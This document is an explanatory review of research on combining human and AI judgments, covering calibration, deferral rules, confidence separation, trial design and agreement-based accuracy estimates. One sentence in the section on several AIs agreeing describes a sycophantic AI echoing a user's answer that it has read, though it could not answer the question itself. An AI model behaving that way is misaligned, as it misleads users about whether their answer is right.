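The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which two or more judges each state a probability that the answer is yes. It assumes that every judge is perfectly calibrated, so when a judge says 70%, the answer is yes in exactly 70% of those cases. A judge working alone answers yes when the probability is above 50%. A fixed rule assigns one answer, yes or no, to each combination of probabilities and uses no other information. The theorem states that any fixed rule will sometimes be less accurate than the least accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

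The construction in their proof gives the following example with 12 patients:

| Patients | True condition | Doctor's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | Ill | 100% | 70% |

Suppose a doctor and an AI model are both calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 40% chance of being ill, and two of them are. The model gives ten patients a 70% chance, and seven of them are ill. Alone, the doctor is right about ten patients and the model about nine. If they follow whoever is more confident, they get nine right, one fewer than the doctor alone. This is because three healthy patients are in both groups, and the model is 70% sure they are ill while the doctor is only 60% sure they are healthy, so the team calls them ill.

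If we add 12 more patients for whom the doctor and the model swap roles, each is right about 19 of the 24 patients (79%), but the rule is right about only 18 (75%). Averaging the two probabilities also gets 18 patients right.

The general proof works the same way. If a rule does not always follow the same judge, then for each judge there is some combination of probabilities for which the rule overrules that judge. Peng and colleagues construct a population in which the rule is wrong whenever this combination occurs, although every judge remains calibrated. In that population, the overruled judge does better than the rule, and every other judge does at least as well as the rule. They then mix one such population for each judge, and in the mixture the rule does worse than every judge.

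Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes each judge separately. The doctor's 40% is correct as an average over five patients, but the model gives three of them 70%, and none of those three is ill. A hospital that had recorded the outcomes for each pair of probabilities would know this and could diagnose all 24 patients correctly.

The theorem has an exception for certainty. A calibrated judge who states exactly 0% or 100% is never wrong, so the others can safely defer to that judge. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors, as automated systems do with line calls in tennis. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the cases where the two judges disagree may be the 5% in which the confident judge is wrong. People and models are sometimes wrong when they claim to be certain, so a team would still have to check against outcomes whether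 the exception applies.

The theorem shows that every such rule can fail in the worst case, but not how often rules fail in hospitals or offices. It also depends on scoring judges by how many answers they get right. If the score is squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the least accurate judge. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers. They see two ways around the theorem. Either the judges' predictions are independent, or past outcomes are used to learn how the predictions relate. Nobody can guarantee that a person's predictions and an AI's are independent, so learning is more practical.

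### What a learned rule needs

Learned rules require data on both the human and the AI, and those data go out of date. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, object that existing methods need extensive data labelled by every expert, and substantial retraining when the group of experts changes. In their alternative, the AI produces a list of plausible answers, and the method then picks the expert who is best at telling those answers apart. On two image datasets, this reduced the number of labels needed per expert by up to 91%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) develops the theory for several experts, but lists changes in their behaviour as outside the scope of its analysis.

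Even a single expert's performance can change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A rule for assigning cases that was trained on average performance would keep sending them to a tired radiologist.

Mou and colleagues therefore trained a system that also uses the time and the expert's recent record. They tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real people labelling images. For a simulated expert whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, ordinary learning to defer reached 90.4% accuracy and the new system 93.7%, more than either the AI or the expert alone. Replaying 200 of the real person's answers gave a similar gain. In simulations of two steadier people, the gains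 were about one and two points. One weakness is that the system receives feedback only on the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases to an expert, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered.

### Routing in practice

Xu et al. and Shi et al. tested several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers they had collected. They fitted confidence scores and thresholds on one set of questions and tested the rules on others. Even with this kind of data, which the theorem's fixed rules lack, the gains were close to zero.

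In the study by Xu and colleagues, the best rule was right on 69.3% of 952 questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The rule gained about four questions, while perfect choices would have gained 85. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could well be zero. The rules kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answer was right no better than chance, although two of those three datasets were among those where people's mistakes differed most from the AI's.

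Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, which varied the dataset, the measure of confidence, how they rescaled it, and the pairing of humans with a model. In each, they could choose between the human and AI answers by following the more confident party, applying a threshold, or using statistical models that predicted whether each party was right. Even when they counted only the rule that did best on the test questions, which should have made the rules look better than they were, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the human committee and the AI. A rule that chose the correct answer whenever either party had it would have beaten Sonnet alone by 12.7 points across the full dataset.

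AI assistance could also distort the choice. Raters who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions reported higher confidence, so the rule selected their answers more often. Combined accuracy was half a point lower than with unassisted raters, though the difference could be due to chance.

A confidence score can contain information and still be too weak to help. Suppose the 80% accurate AI takes 1,000 questions and hands those on which it has low confidence to a person who is right on 70% of whatever they receive. This improves the team's accuracy only if the AI would have been right on fewer than 70% of the questions it hands over.

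| | Stronger signal | Weaker signal |
|---|---|---|
| AI's 200 wrong answers with low confidence | 100 | 100 |
| AI's 800 right answers with low confidence | 160 | 240 |
| Questions handed over | 260 | 340 |
| Right answers the AI would have given on them | 160 | 240 |
| Right answers the person gives on them | 182 | 238 |
| Change in right answers | +22 | −2 |

With the weaker signal, the AI is wrong on 29% of its low-confidence answers and 15% of the others. Handing the low-confidence questions to the person still gains nothing, because the AI is about as accurate on them as the person is. With the stronger signal, the team gains 22 of the 140 right answers that a perfect chooser would add. Real teams would often gain less, because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

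### Confidence that separates right from wrong

To gain from its disagreements, a team needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this metacognitive sensitivity, and it is easy to confuse with calibration. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

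An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help anyone choose which of its answers to accept. Another AI might report 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, yet a user who learned the pattern could spot all of its errors. Developers can correct the second AI's calibration by rescaling its scores, but rescaling can't make the first AI's confidence useful because all its answers have the same score.

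Shi and colleagues found that confidence only partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for the level of agreement within the human committees. Rescaling improved calibration across the pooled data but did not consistently make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

*Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much separation matters. The study randomly assigned each of 110 people to one of five AIs. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched a three-second animation of moving dots, identified which of four colours was the most common, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own before learning the correct answer. The last column of the table is calculated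 from the average accuracies, on the assumption that people's errors and the AI's were independent.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People's first answers | People's final answers | Ceiling if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 85% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 85% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 84% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 81% |

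The first four AIs were equally accurate, and the highest accuracy people could have reached with each was about the same, but people's final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%. People did barely better than the AI when its confidence was uninformative, and 12 points better when its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones nearly perfectly.

The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, but people working with it did significantly better than those with a 66% accurate AI whose AUC was 0.89 or less. They could rely on it when it was confident and on themselves otherwise. Their final answers must have differed from the AI's in at least 23% of rounds, because that is the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. Someone choosing an AI by its accuracy, or by how often people ended up agreeing with it, could easily have rejected this one.

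Few real systems separate their right and wrong answers this well. Sonnet's 0.73 is closest to the second row, where people finished only three points above the AI. The participants also had constant feedback, which let them learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. Li and Steyvers add that separation makes no difference when the person is only guessing, because the best policy then is always to follow the AI.

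Combining human and AI judgments with learned weights can work when confidence helps predict accuracy and the two sides are close in ability. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had neuroscientists and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 choose between real summaries of experiments and versions with altered results. Their method counts each answer as positive or negative depending on which version it favours, multiplies it by the judge's confidence and a weight learned from other cases, and adds up the results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved accuracy for every model and every group of models. Without the confidence scores, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than the models alone.

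On noisy photographs, adding a human helped whether or not the method used confidence. The researchers had avoided the strongest available language models because they expected people to add little to a much better partner.

### How far do correlated errors limit a team?

A team's gain therefore depends on how much the two sides' errors overlap and on how well each side's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is called metacognitive sensitivity. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to derive exact limits on this gain. Their results cover rules that combine two answers and two confidence scores, but not discussions in which people reach a new answer. They state that a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the two sides' errors is below a threshold. When both sides are equally accurate, they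 put that threshold at about the accuracy the two share. They also state that the gain grows with the square root of the difference between the two sides' metacognitive sensitivities.

These limits can't be taken as exact. For two parties who are each 80% accurate, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper's text gives the threshold as 0.8. Guo, Wu and Yiu restrict the formula to accuracies near 50%, but their examples use 75% and 80%. Their formula for the best team accuracy has a similar problem. For two independent judges who are each 80% accurate, it gives 97.7%, but at least one of them is right in only 96% of cases.

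Part of the trouble is that the paper's formula for sensitivity measures how well a judge's evidence separates "yes" cases from "no" cases, which largely determines accuracy, rather than how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The upper limit on the gain is also zero when the two sides are equally sensitive, which contradicts another formula in the paper. The paper only sketches its proofs and leaves the full derivations to an extended version.

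An earlier model gives a more plausible account. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, represent each judge's evidence as a noisy score for every possible answer and calculate how accurate an ideal combination would be. If two judges are equally good and their scores have correlation r, combining them multiplies the strength of the evidence by

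√(2 ÷ (1 + r))

Combining the scores of two equally accurate judges improves accuracy whenever the correlation between their scores is below 1, but the gain shrinks as the correlation rises. On yes-or-no questions, two judges who are each 75% accurate would together reach 83% if their scores were independent, 79% at a correlation of 0.4, and 77% at 0.7. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 are close to what Steyvers and colleagues estimated for human-AI pairs and pairs of humans, respectively, when they classified noisy photographs. At 0.9, the gain is only about half a percentage point.

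These correlations are between the underlying scores, so they are not directly comparable with correlations between errors. The formula also assumes that whoever combines the judgements knows how reliable and how correlated the judges are. When one judge is much weaker than the other, a higher correlation can improve the combined judgement, because the weaker judge's score helps to estimate the noise they share.

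The data that Guo, Wu and Yiu analysed are consistent with this weaker claim. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs on the same kind of photographs, those below their threshold gained an average of 4.2 points over the better member, while those above it gained 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Strongly correlated errors leave little to gain, but the results do not establish a sharp limit.

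### When choosing is not enough

All of these selection rules can fall short when the best decision requires information from both the person and the AI. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task in which the AI sees one feature of each case and the person sees another. Neither can always find the right answer alone, and handing the case from one to the other still leaves one feature unused.

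In an extreme case, the two sides agree completely but gain nothing from what each knows. Suppose a doctor knows the result of one test and an AI knows the result of another. Each test is positive half the time, whatever the other shows, and the patient is ill exactly when the results differ. One result alone doesn't help predict illness, so both put the probability at 50%. They agree on every patient, and telling each other their probabilities changes nothing. If they shared the test results, they would diagnose everyone correctly.

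Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use an abstract form of this example to show that two parties can agree without having pooled what they know. They then design a procedure that does better in less extreme cases. In each case, the parties take turns stating a numerical prediction, revise it in response to the other's, and then learn the true answer. The researchers prove that over many cases the final predictions can be about as accurate, in squared error, as the best of a chosen set of models that see both parties' information.

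The guarantee requires that whenever the combined information would improve on a constant guess, at least one side's own information also improves on it a little. The two medical tests fail this condition, so the doctor and the AI would have to share the actual results.

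## How should a study be run to show what each side contributed?

To show who corrected whom, researchers have to collect the human's and the AI's answers before either can influence the other. They also need enough cases in which the human or the AI is wrong, and a way to handle decisions whose correctness nobody can check afterwards.

### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a diagnostic model helps its radiologists. It first chooses scans for which it can establish a reference answer independently of the radiologists and the model. Shi and colleagues required such an answer for every task in their study, and excluded tasks that could not be scored the same way for people and the model.

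The model then analyses every scan without seeing the radiologists' notes, since models often repeat a diagnosis that a doctor gives them. The hospital should save the exact output it will show, because the model may answer differently on another run.

In a typical trial described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, which showed whether they had read the explanation. Finally, they gave a second prediction and confidence rating.

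The log should record what people switched to, as well as whether they switched. In the quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams agreed on an answer without help and did not learn whether it was right. After seeing the AI systems' suggestions, they could keep their answer, adopt a suggestion or give a new one. The paper states that comparing a team's answers before and after isolates the AI's effect. This slightly overstates what the comparison shows, because people sometimes correct themselves when they look at a question again. A comparison group that answers twice without AI would show how often that happens.

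Researchers should also assign the conditions at random. If only the day shift used the AI, for example, it might do better just because the night shift was tired. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a related safeguard in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Each participant worked under all three conditions, and three versions of the experiment rotated the photographs so that each pair of faces appeared under every condition. This prevented skilled participants or easy photographs from favouring one condition.

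### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that most researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, which is not how people use AI in practice. Asking first may make people think harder or cling to their first answer.

The evidence on whether answering first helps is mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which it improved the team's performance. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites studies in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, and another that found no significant difference in accuracy.

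Kokje and colleagues compared the two designs. In their last experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the concurrent condition, people saw the AI's answer with the photographs. In the sequential condition, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table gives shares of all decisions in each condition, calculated from the published percentages.

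| | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | not recorded | 88.3% |
| Catches | unknown | 9.8% |
| Accepted catches | unknown | 5.8% |
| False alarms | unknown | 5.6% |
| Harmful switches | unknown | 0.9% |
| Right final answers | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Final answers matching the AI's | 89.0% | 91.3% |

People were more accurate in both conditions than without AI, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. But only the sequential condition shows how the improvement came about. People accepted 59% of the catches and 16% of the false alarms, so they could often tell them apart.

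When people answered before seeing the AI's advice (the sequential condition), 38% of their final answers matched the AI's mistake in cases where it was wrong, compared with 28% in the concurrent condition. The 38% includes the 26% of cases in which people had already made the same mistake on their own. They saw advice only when they disagreed with it, so nothing prompted them to reconsider those answers. Comparing the concurrent condition's 28% with the 16% of wrong advice that people accepted in the sequential condition would wrongly favor answering first, because the 16% counts only cases where they saw the advice.

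A hospital that wants to predict the effect of its software in daily use should compare radiologists who see the AI's answer at the usual moment with radiologists who have no AI. To learn which errors the AI catches, it also needs radiologists to record an answer before they see the AI's. It can include both designs in one study and check whether asking for a first answer changes the final accuracy. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) compared showing the AI's answer from the start with showing it after a first answer. They tested 19 veterinary radiologists and also measured time, confidence and how useful the AI seemed. Such comparisons are uncommon. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only four used a concurrent design, in which the AI's answer is visible from the start.

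Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model that infers from people's final decisions how they rely on the AI's advice, so a study doesn't have to ask for a first answer. The model's estimates closely matched people's behaviour in both a concurrent and a sequential experiment. Such a model can describe a person's general strategy, but it can't establish what a particular radiologist would have said about a particular scan.

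### How many cases are enough?

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of human errors, not the number of cases. If radiologists are wrong on 5% of 200 scans, the study contains ten errors. If the AI is right on six of them, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so the AI might catch a third of errors or most of them. The table shows how the interval narrows in larger studies, using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

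| Scans | Human errors | Catches | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 8,000 | 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Studies of overreliance need enough AI errors for the same reason. In the face-matching experiment, the AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each block, and Kokje and colleagues suggest that some of their comparisons lacked statistical power as a result. Recruiting more people would have helped only partly. The 86 participants made 258 decisions per condition on pairs the AI got wrong, but those decisions involved just nine different pairs of faces, and other faces might have given a different result.

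### Adding errors to the sample

Collecting 8,000 scans is expensive, so researchers often enrich a sample by including more difficult cases than normal work would contain. This makes the catch rate more precise, but it distorts every figure that depends on how common errors are. Suppose an AI catches 60% of human errors and contradicts 10% of right answers, and people accept 60% of its catches and 30% of its false alarms:

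| 200 scans | Normal sample | Enriched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors | 10 | 100 |
| Catches | 6 | 60 |
| False alarms | 19 | 10 |
| Share of contradictions that are catches | 24% | 86% |
| Accepted catches | 3.6 | 36 |
| Harmful switches | 5.7 | 3 |
| Net gain in right answers | −2.1 | +33 |

The AI and its users behave identically in both samples, yet the AI looks very helpful in the enriched one and does slight harm in normal work. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the rates in the enriched sample and applying them to the normal number of errors. This assumes that the rates are the same in normal work, which is doubtful. Kokje and colleagues cite a study by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy without being told what it was. People who find that the AI's objections are nearly always right in the enriched sample may accept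 more of them than they would at work.

If researchers find the extra errors by using the AI to search old scans for missed tumours, the sample will contain only errors that the AI can catch.

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that were hard for AI. They required a test model to score below 70%, and rejected two sets of questions on which it scored about 96%. Their finding that people could correct the AI on roughly one question in eight therefore doesn't show how often people could do so in ordinary use. They also dropped two datasets they had accepted, one partly because it was unrealistic and the other because it overlapped with another dataset. They disclosed this because removing data afterwards can make such results impossible to reproduce.

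Researchers can also plant errors, so that they know where every error is. However, as with the mistakes planted in AI research papers, people may catch planted errors at a different rate from real ones. The same concern applies to simulated AI, which seven of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used. Simulation lets researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, but real systems often fail on cases that people also find difficult. If a simulation places its errors at random, many will fall on easy cases, and the study will overstate how well people spot AI errors.

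### Testing the difference

When two parties answer the same questions, cases that both get right or both get wrong don't show which of them is better. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947, therefore uses only the cases on which exactly one is right. If b is the number that only the first party gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, then

Test statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

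If the two are equally accurate, each of these cases is as likely to favour one party as the other, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time by chance. In Shi and colleagues' data, the unassisted committee alone was right on about 503 questions and Sonnet alone on about 613. The statistic is 110² ÷ 1,116, or about 10.8, so Sonnet's small lead is unlikely to be luck. The test assumes that the questions are independent, but Shi and colleagues drew 800 of theirs from 172 conversations, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than a value of 10.8 would normally indicate.

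The test can also compare a person's first and final answers. If people always keep their answer or take the AI's, b is the number of accepted catches and c the number of harmful switches. With so few cases, researchers should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In the study with 200 scans, the radiologists could accept at most six catches. If they accepted all six and made no harmful switches, the result would be barely significant (p = 0.03), but one harmful switch would raise p to 0.125.

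### Two errors in collecting the data

Even a well-designed study can go wrong when researchers process the answers. Shi and colleagues found two such errors in their own work and corrected them before publishing.

The first concerned the size of the committees. The researchers had collected some answers before they built their rating platform. These answers weren't labeled as assisted or unassisted, so the software counted them all as unassisted. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted committees averaged 7.26 answers per question, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted ones. A larger committee is usually more accurate even if its members are no better. If each member is independently right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. The extra answers made the unassisted committees look stronger and reversed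 the apparent effect of AI assistance. Shi and colleagues removed the old answers.

The second error had the opposite effect. On questions about cultural knowledge, people marked four statements as true or false, but the program that read their answers accepted only one format and silently discarded others, such as "1. TRUE". This removed 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those from people who worked through Gemini's smaller questions, because that interface restricted what they could type. The lost answers accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on these questions. A more flexible program recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 answers.

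The accuracy figures would not have shown either error, but counting the usable answers under each condition would have exposed both. Shi and colleagues recommend doing this count and testing the whole process on a small scale first.

### When only some outcomes are visible

A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, so some cases have no reference answer.

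*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a partial solution and applies it to bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The researchers count a signature bond as a mistake if the person would commit a new offence, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed one on a signature bond. When the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond.

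Their solution is to decide at random whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 280 |

With the recommendation, the judge wrongly releases 20 fewer people. The number of unnecessary bail demands is unknown in both groups. But because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would not offend on a signature bond. The judge with the recommendation released ten fewer of them, and must therefore have demanded unnecessary bail from ten more. Overall, the judge made ten fewer mistakes, although the total remains unknown. In general,

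Change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

The published article omits the minus sign at one point, but its theorem includes it.

The method assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision, and that recommendations in earlier cases don't influence later decisions. The second assumption may not hold exactly. A judge who often sees the recommendations may learn to predict them and apply the same reasoning in other cases, which would hide part of their effect.

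In the court experiment, the recommendations came from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests. According to the counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. An evaluation based on agreement would therefore show a 5.6-point improvement, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. The preprint reports the same for missed court dates and violent offences.

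The formula never decided a case by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well it would have done. The main uncertainty comes from 159 cases in which it recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash bail. They could still establish that the formula would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, as would Llama 3, a language model from Meta that received the same information. The data show that the judge is preferable to the formula if an unnecessary bail demand is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is preferable.

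These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the definition of a mistake doesn't account for whether cash bail would have prevented the offence. In the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the experiment also didn't record an initial decision made before seeing it, so we can't tell how many errors the formula corrected or caused.

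## When is agreement useful evidence?

For many decisions, such as bail, nobody can establish a reference answer for every case. Agreement may then be the only evidence available. It can be good evidence, because two judges who answer independently are more likely to match on a right answer than on a wrong one.

### The chance that an agreed answer is right

Take again the 70% accurate human and the independent 80% accurate AI. On yes-or-no questions, both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so the chance that a matching answer is right is 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or 90%. In general,

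P(right, given a match) = share both right ÷ (share both right + share identically wrong)

The match raises the chance that the human is right from 70% to 90%. If the AI sometimes copies the human's first answer, a match is worth less:

| AI | Both right | Both wrong | Answers match | Chance that a matching answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56% | 6% | 62% | 90% |
| Copies half the time | 63% | 18% | 81% | 78% |
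| Always copies | 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

If a human is right 70% of the time and the AI always copies the human's answer, the chance that an answer they agree on is right is still 70%. It is also 70% when the human's answer matches a coin flip, so for agreement to be useful evidence, the AI has to be better than chance as well as independent of the human.

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are more options. If a question has four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the independent human and AI would give the same wrong answer in 2% of cases, and an answer they agreed on would be right 97% of the time. The 97% figure would be lower if one wrong answer were especially tempting.

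Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence even if nobody copies. In the data of Shi and colleagues, the unassisted committees and Sonnet were both right on 49.8% of items and both wrong on 22.0%. If all of these count as matches, a matching answer was right 69% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the committees' answers overall. Independent errors at the same accuracies would have made a matching answer right 76% of the time, so Sonnet's agreement added about seven percentage points, roughly half the gain expected under independence.

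### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

The same arithmetic can run backwards. If a hospital knows that its doctors are right with probability p on yes-or-no questions, and if the doctors' and the AI's errors are independent, the agreement rate A reveals the AI's accuracy:

AI's accuracy = (A + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

With p at 70% and agreement at 62%, the formula correctly gives 80%. But if the AI copies just one answer in ten, agreement rises to 65.8% and the estimate to about 90%, while the AI's measured accuracy is 79%. If it copies half of the answers, the estimate is 128%, which is impossible, so the hospital would at least know that the assumption is wrong.

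With three judges, nobody's accuracy needs to be known beforehand. If all errors are independent and A₁₂ is the agreement rate between judges 1 and 2, then

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1) × (2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose a doctor who is 70% accurate agrees with each of two AIs on 62% of cases, and the AIs agree with each other on 68%. The right-hand side is 0.24 × 0.24 ÷ 0.36 = 0.16, which gives the doctor's accuracy as 70%. The same calculation gives 80% for each AI. (The agreement rates would also fit judges who are right only 30%, 20% and 20% of the time, so the method has to assume that most judges beat chance.)

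However, two AIs rarely err independently. If their errors correlate at 0.60, as Sonnet's and Gemini's did, two AIs that are each 80% accurate will agree on about 87% of cases. The formula then estimates that both AIs are 93% accurate and the doctor is 64% accurate. A hospital that relied on these estimates would overrate its software and underrate its doctors, because the formula treats the AIs' shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

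Some conclusions need no assumption about errors. On yes-or-no questions, every disagreement means one party is wrong, so the two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If a doctor and a model disagree on 38% of patients, at least one of them is wrong on 19% or more.

Hospitals can test whether errors are independent by checking a random sample of the matching diagnoses. For hospital B in the example at the beginning, checking 30 of the 90 matching diagnoses would reveal ten errors on average.

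### When several AIs agree

People can use agreement between AI systems in a similar way. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports a quiz experiment in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Each team gave its own answer, then saw suggestions from two of the systems before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI's answers 59.4%, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams slightly exceeded the 81.2% ceiling because they sometimes worked out an answer that neither they nor the AIs had initially proposed.

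When teams revised an answer, they relied on agreement between the two AIs for about 55% of their choices. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when they disagreed, even if one was right. The AIs' confidence scores were a much poorer guide, and teams that chose by them were right only about half the time.

The paper reports that teams were right every time they followed the AIs' agreement, but this figure covers only questions on which the team or at least one AI had the right answer. It leaves out questions on which the AIs shared a mistake and the team was also wrong, so it doesn't show that agreement between AIs is always reliable. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often teams gave up a right answer when the AIs agreed on a wrong one. The rate is more than 10% in the text but zero in an appendix table.

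The two AIs received the question but not the team's answer, so the team could learn something new when the AIs agreed. By contrast, a sycophantic AI that has read the user's answer can repeat it even if it couldn't answer the question itself. Still, the two AIs were not fully independent, since developers had built many of the 16 systems on the same few language models.

An AI that has not seen the team's answer can still mislead the team by making the same mistake. In 31 cases, the team's first answer was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 3.9% of all cases in which they were wrong and the right answer was available. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be part of the explanation, but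 the 31 cases include only misleading matches. Keeping an answer that an AI has confirmed may still be a good policy on average, because quiz questions have so many possible answers that independent parties seldom give the same wrong one.

### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Users rarely do these calculations, but they treat agreement as a sign of quality. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. In the first of three experiments, 301 people answered 20 questions on which earlier participants had felt confident. They saw a model's prediction after each answer but never learned which predictions were correct.

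The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models, which gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions. All three were right on 14 of the 20. People then answered ten questions on which confidence was usually low and every model gave the same answers. Those whose model had agreed most often switched to its answer significantly more than those whose model had agreed least often (p = 0.004). They followed it more whether it was right or wrong, and rated it as more accurate and competent.

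Someone who is sure of their own answers will take the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy, which is what the formula above gives when p is 100%. In this experiment, the majority was right on only 14 of the 20 questions. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes, so it could not have corrected any of them, yet people relied on it more than on the model that agreed least. That model was wrong on six other questions but right on all six that the majority missed, so it could have corrected every one of the majority's errors.

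Telling people the model's accuracy largely removed this effect. In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 questions that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The stated accuracy now influenced how much they relied on the model, and earlier agreement had no significant overall effect. But measuring accuracy requires reference answers for at least a sample of cases.

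The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on questions where they felt confident made people rely on it less, but only if they had also felt confident on the questions where they agreed. This comparison is weaker than the others because Lu and Yin had to leave out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups' agreement rates similar.

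A close follow-up did not find the same effect on reliance. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The model matched each participant's first answer on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. In later cases, how often people followed the model depended little on this earlier agreement. Only people who had not learned the outcomes showed some signs of relying on the model more after medium agreement than after low agreement.

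Unlike Lu and Yin, Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people tended to be unsure. They also showed participants the model's probabilities and said these were well calibrated. People may have less need to judge a model by whether it agrees with them if they have other information about its quality, or if they don't expect their own answers to be right.

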